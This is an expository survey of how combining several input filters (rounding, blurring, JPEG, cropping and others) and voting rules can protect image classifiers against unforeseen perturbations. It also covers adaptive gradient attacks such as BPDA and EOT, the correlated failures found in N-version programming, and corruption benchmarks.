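# Combining Different Input Filters to Resist Unknown Perturbations

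## Unknown perturbations, filters and ways to combine them

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Small changes to the picture can make it choose the wrong class. Some of these changes are accidental effects of weather, cameras or file formats, while others are deliberate. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a classifier get it wrong. The term "perturbation" covers both accidental and deliberate changes.

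One way to defend a classifier is to pass its input through a filter, a transformation such as compression or blurring that should destroy the perturbation but leave the object recognisable. Text can be filtered too, for instance by rewording the sentence. A filter and the model that classifies its output form a branch. Since no single filter removes every perturbation, a designer can run several branches on the same input and combine their answers, hoping that the others succeed where one fails. Whether they will depends a good deal on who or what chose the perturbation.

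### One picture and three ways to spoil it

Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, are 32 pixels on each side. Each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a colour photograph of a horse at this size is a list of 3,072 numbers. Each number is a brightness step from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. An attacker could move every number up or down by 8 steps, which a person would hardly notice. The attacker could also turn a few black pixels white or rotate the whole picture by 20 degrees.

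Researchers measure the size of such changes with norms. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the three usual ones, and fooled a network on the same starting images under each of them:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ, however much they differ.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
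- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single number.

An L∞ limit of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets every colour value move by up to 8 brightness steps. If all 3,072 values of the horse picture move by that much, L0 is 1,024 and L2 is 1.74. If a single black pixel turns white instead, L0 is 1, L∞ is 1 and L2 is 1.73, almost the same. So which perturbation counts as small depends on the norm. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that an L∞ limit loose enough to allow one white dot also allows pictures that are entirely black or entirely white.

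None of these measures captures rotation well. The rotated horse looks the same to a person, but most pixels have changed value. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) combined rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture. When they picked the worst combination for each image, the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 model fell from 93% to 3%. Making a model robust to small pixel changes did not make it robust to rotation.

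A filter placed in front of the model removes some perturbations but not others. Rounding the colours to a coarser scale removes most shifts of 8 steps, but a white dot stays white. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, deletes the dot but does much less about a shift that moves all the neighbours the same way. Neither filter straightens a tilted image. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) reports that, on handwritten digits, rounding every pixel to black or white restored the right label on all the examples from one L∞ attack and on none from its L0 counterpart.

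### Three meanings of "unknown"

A perturbation is unknown in the mildest sense when the designer did not foresee it and nobody chose it, as with fog, sensor noise or a tilted camera. Engstrom and colleagues found that even randomly drawn rotations and shifts could reduce accuracy by up to 30%. Searching for the most harmful version of a perturbation makes a large difference, however. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) compared random fog and snow with fog and snow optimised against the classifier. The random weather had minimal effect, while the optimised weather produced confident errors even though its snowflakes were fainter.

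In a static attack, the attacker searches for a perturbation that fools the model but does not take the defence into account. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017), for example, includes an attacker who has full access to the model's internals but is unaware of the filters. Attackers who know the internals are called white-box. A black-box attacker can only query the model, or train an imitation of it and attack that instead. Attacking an imitation relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another.

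The hardest case is the adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the filters and the rule that combines them. The defender still does not know which perturbation will arrive, but the attacker chooses it after studying the defence. If the filters are chosen at random, the attacker is usually assumed to know the probability of each filter but not which one is drawn. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) also makes this assumption. *FENCEBOX* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) excludes attackers who know the model but not the defence, following Kerckhoffs's principle that security should not depend on keeping the method secret. This is a sound default, and it also means that robust accuracy (the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack) is hard to interpret without knowing which attacker was used to measure it.

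An attacker may also choose among types of perturbation. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) distinguish the average error over several types from the error when an attacker picks the worst type for each input, which is the measure that matters for security. They also describe attacks that combine types, such as a slight rotation with a little pixel noise, and prove that in some settings the combination is stronger than either type alone.

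### What each filter throws away

Researchers have no agreed list of filters. Qiu and colleagues sort 15 into distortion, compression and noise injection, while *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) uses 33 in seven groups. Knowing six families is enough to follow the cases here.

Quantisation removes fine differences of shade by rounding colour values. Guo and colleagues use 3 bits per colour, which leaves eight levels about 36 brightness steps apart. Rounding usually removes a shift of 8 steps. But if the shades are evenly spread, the shift moves roughly one value in five across a rounding boundary, and the filter then enlarges the shift from 8 steps to about 36.

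Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels more alike, which removes fine texture along with isolated specks. JPEG compression cuts the picture into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of waves, and rounds the strength of each wave, so that weak, fine patterns disappear. One of the attacks by Kang and colleagues perturbs those wave strengths directly.

Geometric filters crop, shift, rotate or rescale the picture, discarding the exact position that many adversarial patterns depend on. In 2017, Guo and colleagues tested cropping against static attacks. They took 30 random crops of each attacked picture, enlarged them, and averaged the model's predictions. The model classified 40 to 60% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with a maximum of 76% for unperturbed pictures.

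Adding noise hides faint patterns, both the attacker's and the image's own. Masking covers or deletes everything in part of the input, so it works better against a perturbation confined to one spot than against a widespread one, most of which it leaves in place. Some filters fit more than one category. For example, one in Guo and colleagues' paper drops half the pixels at random, then rebuilds the smoothest image consistent with the rest.

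All of this costs something on clean inputs, because the classifier could have used some of what the filter removed.

### From several branches to one answer

The design that takes the least computation feeds every filtered copy to one shared model, but filtered images look different from the ones the model learned from. A designer can instead train a separate model on each filter's output, which requires one training run per filter. Guo and colleagues found their best filters particularly effective when the network had learned from transformed images.

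Filters can also run in sequence or side by side. A sequence produces one heavily processed picture, so the model runs only once, but later filters can't restore what earlier ones discarded. Side by side, each filter processes a fresh copy of the picture, and the model runs once per copy. The defence that Sitawarin and colleagues study combines the two by putting each of several copies through its own random sequence of filters and classifying them all with one network. Branches can also merge before the output. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, shift the picture slightly in several directions and merge the network's internal features.

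The aggregation rule turns the branches' outputs into one answer. Suppose three branches put the probability of "horse" at 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45, and the rest on "dog". A majority vote gives "dog", two to one. Averaging gives "horse", with a mean probability of 0.62. A unanimity rule accepts a label only if every branch agrees on it, so here it would abstain (decline to classify). A fourth rule flags the input as suspicious when the branches' outputs differ by more than a set threshold. In experiments by Sitawarin and colleagues, averaging did better than majority voting. No rule can be relied on to classify an input correctly when most branches make the same mistake. A system that abstains on or flags too many ordinary pictures is of little use.

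### How an attacker searches through a filter

Most attacks follow a gradient. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the true class, and its gradient with respect to the input tells the attacker, for each of the 3,072 values, whether raising or lowering it would make the loss grow. The fast gradient sign method takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its true class, ℓ the loss and ε the L∞ limit. With ε = 8/255, every pixel value moves by 8/255 in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings any change larger than ε back within the limit.

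A filter can disrupt an attacker's gradient-based search for adversarial examples. Rounding is the simplest case. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere and the attacker has no direction to follow. This effect is called gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but the usual method no longer finds them.

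Athalye and colleagues introduced a way round it, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the filter g returns something close to its input, the attacker can run the picture through the real filter on the way forward and pretend on the way back that the filter did nothing:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

If the attacker computes gradients as if the filter did nothing, the direction is slightly wrong at every step, but over many steps it is good enough. Where this approximation is too crude, the attacker substitutes another smooth function that resembles the filter. Both approaches depend on a close approximation, so *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) looks for filters whose output is far from their input. However, some filters that move pixels a long way, such as cropping and rescaling, are differentiable,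 so the attacker can differentiate through the entire pipeline, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains. A poor approximation also misleads the evaluator, because a bad attack makes the defence look strong. Sitawarin and colleagues found this problem in earlier tests of random filters.

For random filters the standard tool is expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step the attacker draws several filters t, computes the gradient through each, and follows the average, which works because

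∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

The resulting perturbation survives the typical filter instead of one particular draw. If the system averages the outputs of a fixed set of filters, the attacker can add up the gradients of all the branches without sampling. With random filters, the attacker's gradient averages are noisy. Sitawarin and colleagues show that reducing this noise makes the attack considerably stronger, so a defence that withstands a basic EOT attack may still fail against a better one.

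In 2018, Athalye and colleagues used these methods to test nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masking. The attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, and accuracy with Guo and colleagues' filters dropped to 0%. The paper also lists symptoms of masking, such as a black-box attack beating a white-box one, or a looser limit on the perturbation not helping the attacker.

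Recent designs show the same gap. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) combines the original picture with four randomly filtered copies and gives more weight to views that agree with the rest. On a set of paintings, with a limit of 8/255, its accuracy was about 73% on adversarial examples transferred from another model. Against EOT with eight draws per step, accuracy was 6 to 7%, and a plain average did about as well as the weighting. *T-VSS* (Jang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) corrects and averages 64 views of each picture. On photographs of flowers, its accuracy was 45.1% against an attacker unaware of the defence and 4.0% against one who used EOT; on textures, the figures were 33.3% and 7.2%. With a different network, ResNet-50, the two EOT figures were 40.1% and 26.7%, so accuracy does not always collapse under EOT, although the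 paper's main tests attack this network under a much tighter limit of 1/255.

Gradients aren't always necessary either. They work badly for rotations and shifts, and Engstrom and colleagues found their worst cases by trying all 775 combinations on a grid, which requires only the model's answers.

### Adversarial training

Filters are usually compared with adversarial training, a defence that doesn't use them. It searches for a damaging perturbation of each training picture, within a chosen limit, trains the model to classify the perturbed picture correctly, and repeats this as the model changes. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031 in tests by Athalye and colleagues, where most of the other defences fell below 10%. *FPT-Noise* (2025) still lists it as a key defence, but also lists long training, a need for large amounts of data and some loss of accuracy on clean pictures as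 drawbacks.

Adversarial training also requires the trainer to pick a perturbation type in advance, which is a drawback when the perturbation is unknown. Kang and colleagues scored models on a scale where 100 roughly matches a model trained against the attack being tested. When they raised the L∞ training limit from 4 brightness steps to 32, the score against L∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average score against six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8.

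Tramèr and Boneh use a toy problem to show how such a conflict can arise. Each input has one strong feature that usually matches the label and many weak features that each lean slightly towards it. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists tiny changes to every feature but fails when the strong one is changed a lot, and a classifier that adds up the weak features has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. For suitable limits on the changes, they prove that no classifier can average better than random guessing over the two attacks. The conflict was milder on real data, where models they trained on several perturbation types at once usually lost 5 to 10 percentage points compared with models trained on a single type. They also warn that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type, may be robust to neither.

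## When a vote among filters beats a single filter

If three branches each misclassify 20% of perturbed pictures, a majority vote among them may misclassify anywhere from none to 30% of the pictures, depending on how the branches' errors overlap.

### Three branches with the same error rate

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that branches that fail on the same picture give it the same wrong label. The majority then fails whenever two or three branches fail. If the failures are independent, so that one branch's failure is no guide to whether another fails, this happens with probability

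3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two branches can fail, and the second covers all three failing. So the vote roughly halves the error rate, from 20% to 10.4%. If the branches all fail on the same pictures, the rate stays at 20%. If no two branches fail on the same picture, the two correct branches always outvote the wrong one.

A vote can also do worse than its members. Suppose branches 1 and 2 both fail on 10% of the pictures, branches 1 and 3 on a different 10%, and branches 2 and 3 on a third 10%. Each branch still fails on 20%, but the majority fails on 30%. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, found the same limits by enumerating the possible patterns of errors. With three classifiers that are each 80% accurate, the majority's accuracy can be anywhere from 70% to 100%.

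Unanimity gives a wrong label only when all three branches are wrong together.

| How the failures overlap | Majority wrong | Unanimity right | Unanimity abstains | Unanimity wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.4% | 51.2% | 48.0% | 0.8% |
| All on the same pictures | 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| No two on the same picture | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Only in pairs, as above | 30% | 70% | 30% | 0% |

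The worst case for a majority vote, in which errors fall on exactly two of the three branches at a time, never produces a wrong label under a unanimity rule, because the third branch always disagrees. But the unanimity rule abstains often, including on some clean pictures. If each branch errs independently on 5% of clean pictures, all three are right on 0.95³, or 85.7%, and the system abstains on almost all of the remaining 14.3%. A majority vote among the same branches would label about 0.7% of the clean pictures wrongly and the rest correctly. Jonas and Evans (2020) report a real example of this tradeoff in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*. On handwritten digits, their ensembles could reduce the error rate on ordinary inputs to essentially zero by rejecting 9.7% of them.

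Assuming that all branches have equal error rates also makes voting look better than it is. If one branch fails on 5% of the pictures and the other two on 30% each, independently, the majority fails on 11.1%, more than twice as often as the best branch alone. A designer who knew which branch was best would use that one. The main reason to vote is that the designer usually doesn't know this when the perturbation is unknown.

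### Some filter works, or the vote works

Accuracy percentages averaged over pictures with different perturbations don't show how each perturbation affects the vote. Suppose there are three filters, and every picture carries one of three types of perturbation, each of which reliably defeats certain filters. If every type defeats exactly one filter, the other two are right and the vote always succeeds. If every type defeats two filters, the vote fails whenever those two agree on a wrong label, even though one of the three filters is right on each picture.

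The losing arrangement is easy to build by accident. A designer might choose rounding to handle small colour shifts, a median filter for white dots and a straightening step for rotation. If each filter repairs only its own type, only one of the three branches can handle each perturbation.

Let s(δ) be the number of branches, out of an odd number N, that classify the picture correctly under perturbation δ. The requirements are then:

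- some filter works: s(δ) ≥ 1 for every δ that may arrive;
- the majority is right: s(δ) ≥ (N + 1)/2 for every such δ;
- a unanimous vote is never wrong: s(δ) ≥ 1, though it gives the right label only if s(δ) = N.

The coverage condition in the first line is enough to keep a unanimous system from accepting a wrong label, but a majority vote gives the right label only if the perturbation leaves more than half of the branches intact. Adding specialists can therefore do harm. If two of three filters handle a perturbation and the designer adds two more that don't, the right label goes from winning two to one to losing three to two. The outcome is a little better if the defeated branches split among different wrong labels, because no wrong label then gets a majority, but neither does the right one.

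When only coverage holds, the system needs a selector that can identify the type of perturbation in each picture, or the branch to trust, without knowing the true label. The branches' confidence is a poor guide, since the optimised fog and snow in Kang and colleagues' tests produced confident errors. In *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022) built PROTECTOR, which first classifies the perturbation and then passes the picture to a model adversarially trained against that type. Against an attacker free to choose among three norms, it beat earlier defences based on adversarial training by more than 5%. They also argue that the attacker faces a trade-off, because a perturbation has to fool both the selector and the model it selects.

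Like other adversarially trained models, PROTECTOR's specialists are trained on perturbation types chosen in advance. An attacker can also combine types. Rotating a picture and adding a little pixel noise, a combination Tramèr and Boneh studied, may defeat two filters when either change alone would have defeated one. Proving that the filters cover every allowed attack usually requires tightly restricting what the attacker may do, for example to altering one small patch that a mask can hide.

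### Condorcet's theorem and common causes

The case for adding more voters goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. His jury theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states it, concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. If every voter is right with the same probability p > ½, and the voters are right or wrong independently, then the probability that a majority of n voters is right

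P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

increases with n (for odd n) and approaches 1. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. With p = 0.8, three voters give 89.6%, the complement of the 10.4% above, and nine give 98.0%.

Voters who never speak to each other can still lack independence if they have seen the same misleading evidence. Such common causes usually make their errors coincide. Branches have many common causes, since they all start from the same perturbed picture and often share a model, or at least the training pictures.

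One repair is to require independence only once the common causes are fixed, which for filters means considering a single picture with a single perturbation. Independence then becomes plausible, but the premise that a typical branch is more likely to be right than wrong fails for some misleading combinations of picture and perturbation. *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich, 2008) shows more generally that no interpretation of the probabilities justifies both premises at once.

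### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers met the same problem when they tried to protect critical systems against programming errors. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a voter compares the versions' outputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. The method's main drawback was the cost of writing every program several times, and interest has revived now that language models write programs cheaply.

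Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the best-known test of whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To be accepted, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, so that common tests would not weed out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

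Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99.03% of the cases. But on 1,255 cases two or more programs failed together, and on two of those, eight did. To test independence, Knight and Leveson calculated from the individual failure rates the probability P that at least two independent programs would fail on the same case, and used the statistic

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

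where n is the million cases and K the 1,255 joint failures. Independence would have produced fewer than 130 joint failures. The value of z was 100.51, while anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

The shared faults came from shared misconceptions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Every common fault found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so using programmers from different universities did not help.

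Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs and that it did not show voting to be useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that, in Knight and Leveson's data, majority votes among three programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

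They also describe a follow-up closer to the case of filters. When a program failed, Ammann and Knight reran it on a slightly altered input instead of running a different program on the same input. The second run failed with a probability anywhere between 0 and 99%, depending on the fault. Similarly, when a single model sits behind several filters, whether a changed input helps depends on how far the model's mistake extends around the original input.

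### Inputs that are hard for every branch

Programmers who work separately can still produce programs that fail together, and Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, give a mathematical account of why. Imagine the whole population of programs that people might write for a task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of these programs that fail on it, in other words its difficulty. A program drawn at random fails on a random input X with probability p = E[θ(X)], the average difficulty. Two programs drawn separately fail on a particular x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

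P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = p² + Var(θ(X))

The first term is what independence would give. The variance can't be negative, so the programs fail together at least as often as independent ones would, and exactly as often only if every input is equally difficult. The intuition is that when one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, which makes it more likely that the other program fails too. For a majority of N programs, with N odd, the formula is

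P(majority fails) = E[ Σ C(N, k) θ(X)ᵏ (1 − θ(X))ᴺ⁻ᵏ ], summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N.

For filters, the population is the set of branches a designer might have built. Suppose that 80% of perturbed pictures are easy, with θ = 0.05, and 20% are hard, with θ = 0.8. The average branch fails on 20% of the pictures. A majority vote of three fails on 18.5%, because it is nearly always right on the easy pictures and wrong on about nine in ten of the hard ones. Adding more branches raises the failure rate slightly, back towards 20%, because a vote among more branches is more likely to be wrong on any picture where θ is above one half.

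Eckhardt and Lee also considered milder cases, in which no input defeats more than a tenth of the programs. Voting then helps a great deal, but much less than it would if the programs failed independently. With an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000, five independent programs would bring the rate below one in a billion, but under their model it takes seventeen. They also proved that if θ(x) is at most one half for every input that occurs in practice, a majority is on average at least as reliable as a single program.

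Eckhardt and Lee's formulas describe averages over random draws from a population, but a designer picks a few particular filters and can measure how often they fail together. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence for software that must almost never fail, because the failures are too rare. Classifiers fail often enough on perturbed pictures for a few thousand tests to give a usable estimate of how often the filters fail together, at least for perturbations like those tested.

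### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's programmers all draw on the same stock of methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the methods differ on purpose, for example by requiring one team to use another programming language. Each method then has its own difficulty function. If one program comes from method A and the other from method B,

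P(both fail) = E[θ_A(X)] · E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X))

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

Suppose half of the pictures carry small colour shifts and half carry white dots. A branch that uses rounding fails on 10% of the shifts and 30% of the dots, and a branch that uses a median filter fails on 30% of the shifts and 10% of the dots. Each fails on 20% overall. If failures are independent within each type, two rounding branches fail together on 5% of all pictures, while one branch of each kind fails together on only 3%. If failures were independent across all pictures, either pair would fail together on 4%.

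In practice, negative covariance is rare. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from Knight and Leveson's programs and found it positive. They found a negative correlation in data from a different experiment, in which the researchers had planted the errors themselves, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. Ruta and Gabrys (2002), in *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, also consider negatively correlated classifiers very unlikely in real problems. Different methods can still help when the covariance is positive, if it is smaller than the variance for a single method and the second method isn't much worse on its own.

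The formula also applies to a pair that fails only when both members fail, such as two safety systems that can each shut down a reactor. For filters, this corresponds to the coverage condition or to a unanimous vote. But Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods in a two-out-of-three majority vote, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that using different methods can make such a vote less reliable than using one method throughout.

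Correlations between pairs of branches don't determine the accuracy of a three-branch majority vote either. Kuncheva and colleagues list every way in which three classifiers can each be right on six objects out of ten. In one arrangement, all three fail on the same two objects and no two fail together on any other, so the majority is right on eight. In another, each pair fails together on two objects of its own, so the majority is right on only four. In both arrangements, any two classifiers are both right on four objects and both wrong on two, so every measure of pairwise correlation is identical.

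### When an attacker chooses the perturbation

In all of these models, chance picks the input. An attacker instead starts from one picture and searches through all the perturbations that the limit allows. For a picture x with true class y, let S be the set of allowed perturbations, and for any wrong label t let

F_i(t) = {δ in S : branch i gives x + δ the label t}

be the set of perturbations that make branch i choose t. A majority of three gives the label t exactly when δ lies in at least two of these sets. The attacker can therefore force a wrong answer if, for some t, F₁(t) and F₂(t) have even one perturbation in common, or F₁(t) and F₃(t), or F₂(t) and F₃(t). A unanimous vote falls only if all three sets share a point. Jonas and Evans define the robustness of majority and unanimous ensembles in this way, counting a rejected input as a success for the defence. An attacker who only wants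 to prevent a correct answer has an easier task: making two branches wrong in any way is enough to stop a majority vote from giving the true label.

The size of the intersection matters a great deal against random perturbations and hardly at all against an attacker who can find it. Suppose F₁(t) and F₂(t) each fill 20% of S and overlap in one millionth of it. A random perturbation would fool both branches about once in a million tries. The correlation between the two failures, measured over random perturbations, would be

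(0.000001 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) ≈ −0.25

which, to three decimal places, is the lowest value possible for two branches that each fail 20% of the time. By this measure they are as complementary as two filters can be. But robust accuracy counts a picture as lost if any allowed perturbation defeats the vote, and here one does. The attacker doesn't have to find it by luck, since the combined gradients of both branches can guide the search. A search may still miss a tiny region, of course, but a failed search doesn't show that the region is empty.

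When a designer chooses filters for their low correlation, that correlation describes only the perturbations used to measure it. Two branches may fail on different kinds of noise and weather and still share a weakness to some pattern that no test included. Jonas and Evans make a similar point about the older literature on diverse classifiers, whose measures assume that inputs arrive independently from a fixed distribution. An attacker can choose inputs that violate this assumption.

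An adversarial example that transfers from one model to another lies in both models' sets, so transfer is evidence that such intersections are common. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) also lists three ensembles from 2019 that used informal methods to make their members differ, and notes that later work showed them to be weak against attacks.

Some ensembles come with a proof that the dangerous intersection is empty. The simplest proof shows that one branch can't be fooled on a given picture, which makes its sets empty and a unanimous vote safe. A majority of three needs two such branches. Jonas and Evans also use a less obvious proof based on the average of the models' scores. If the true class has a higher average score than t under every allowed perturbation, then for each perturbation at least one model scores the true class above t, so the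 models can't all choose t. They trained models on handwritten digits to resist different kinds of confusion between digits, then averaged their outputs. They certified 78.1% of the test pictures with two models and 85.6% with ten, compared with 72.7% for a single model trained to resist every confusion.

Another approach is to make each branch harder to fool before combining them. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) used a majority vote to combine three models that already had strong defences based on adversarial training. The ensemble reached 57.32% robust accuracy, and the paper also developed new white-box attacks aimed at majority votes. Many perturbations that would fool an ordinary model fail against each of these three, so the attacker has fewer candidates that might fool two of them.

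## Unknown image corruptions with no attacker

Fog, sensor noise and heavy compression can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy, but they don't adapt to the defence. Several branches may still fail on the same image, but only by chance, since no attacker has searched for an image that defeats them all.

Researchers usually measure this kind of robustness on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. These datasets contain corrupted copies of the test images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. There are 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression, each applied at five levels of severity.

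### Why one remedy is not enough

The obvious remedy for noise is to train on noisy pictures. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, show that this can make a model much worse on fog, and they explain the trade-off through frequencies. Any picture is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry broad changes of brightness, and high-frequency waves carry edges and fine texture. To find out which waves a corruption C affects, Yin and colleagues subtract the clean picture X from the corrupted one and apply a high-pass filter H, which removes the low frequencies, to the difference:

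share of high frequencies = ‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

The share is relatively high for noise and many kinds of blur, and low for fog and loss of contrast. Yin and colleagues then compared CIFAR-10 models that differed in their training or had a filter in front. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, averaged over the five severities:

| Model | Clean | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Fog | Contrast | All 15 types |
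|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96 | 68 | 73 | 90 | 82 | 77 |
| Training on Gaussian noise | 94 | 92 | 79 | 72 | 57 | 83 |
| Adversarial training | 87 | 83 | 82 | 73 | 77 | 81 |
| Low-pass filter in front | 92 | 74 | 89 | 82 | 69 | 83 |
| AutoAugment | 97 | 78 | 88 | 95 | 95 | 86 |

Training on noise raised accuracy on images with shot noise (the grain in pictures taken in poor light) by about 25 points, but lowered accuracy on images with reduced contrast by about as much. A model trained on noise learns to ignore fine detail and rely on low frequencies, which are the frequencies that fog and loss of contrast disturb. A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, has a similar effect.

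On ImageNet, low-pass and high-pass filters each raised accuracy on one corruption and lowered it on another. Accuracy on images blurred as if by frosted glass was 42% without a filter, 60% with a low-pass filter and 35% with a high-pass filter. On images with fog, the figures were 57%, 40% and 65%. These results are a good reason to run both filters when the corruption is unknown.

Frequency doesn't explain everything. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. The last row of the table also complicates the case for using several branches. AutoAugment is a varied set of training transformations that its designers had tuned for clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations, which resemble corruptions in the test, and the model still beat ordinary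 training on 14 of the 15 types. This single model runs once per picture, so any system of branches ought to be compared with it or something like it.

### Eight versions of the same picture

*Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles* (Yeo, Kar and colleagues, 2021) computes seven further versions of each picture, called middle domains. Two are edge maps, and the others are greyscale, embossed, low-pass filtered, sharpened and wavelet versions (wavelets separate coarse detail from fine). A separate network makes a prediction from each version, and an eighth uses the original. A change in brightness hardly affects an edge map, but the edge map also lacks shading that the network could have used.

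Most of their tests concern scenes instead of single objects. For every pixel of an indoor photograph, the networks estimate depth, the direction in which the surface faces, or how the scene would be shaded under a new light. Each network outputs a prediction ẑ and a scale b, which is its estimate of how large the error will be. If the true value is z, the training loss at that pixel is

|ẑ − z| / b + log b

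A small b makes errors expensive, and a large b is expensive in itself. For a given error, the loss is lowest when b equals the size of the error, so training pushes b towards the error that the network can expect. To merge the paths, Yeo and colleagues weight each one by the inverse of its variance, which is proportional to b²:

merged prediction = Σ (ẑⱼ / bⱼ²) / Σ (1 / bⱼ²)

Suppose one path estimates that a wall is 2 metres away, with b = 0.1, and another estimates 3 metres, with b = 0.3. The weights are 100 and about 11, so the first path gets 90% of the total weight and the merged distance is 2.1 metres. Since the weights vary from pixel to pixel, the merged result can take the floor from one path and a chair from another, and it can be better than the result from any single path.

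Unlike a majority vote, this merging rule can work with only one good path per pixel (the coverage condition), as long as b identifies that path. But networks trained on clean photographs tend to output a small b even when a corruption has ruined their predictions. Yeo and colleagues therefore add a second stage, called sigma training, in which they train each network on pictures with Gaussian noise or Gaussian blur so that b matches its actual error. A penalty keeps ẑ where it was, and the original loss on clean pictures continues to apply to prevent forgetting. This stage improves the error estimates on noisy pictures but not the predictions themselves.

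After sigma training, b followed the error much more closely on corruptions the networks had not seen. Some of these, such as speckle noise and glass blur, closely resemble the noise and blur used in training, so they are a fairly mild test of unfamiliarity. Pixelation and JPEG compression are less similar. Yeo and colleagues report similar performance with other distortions in sigma training.

### How much the different versions add

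Eight networks usually do better than one even when they all receive the same image, so the fair comparison is with a deep ensemble, which consists of copies of one network trained from different random starting weights. On 11 corruptions kept out of training, the merged prediction had a lower average error than both a single network and a deep ensemble of the same size on all three tasks. Its advantage over the deep ensemble grew as Yeo and colleagues added paths, and it remained when they gave the deep ensemble sigma training too. Weighting the eight paths by uncertainty also worked better than averaging them equally.

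The most useful path depended on the corruption. For predicting surface directions, the low-pass path helped most against noise and the sharpened path helped most against contrast changes, in line with the frequency analysis. These tests excluded fog, snow and frost because they don't occur indoors.

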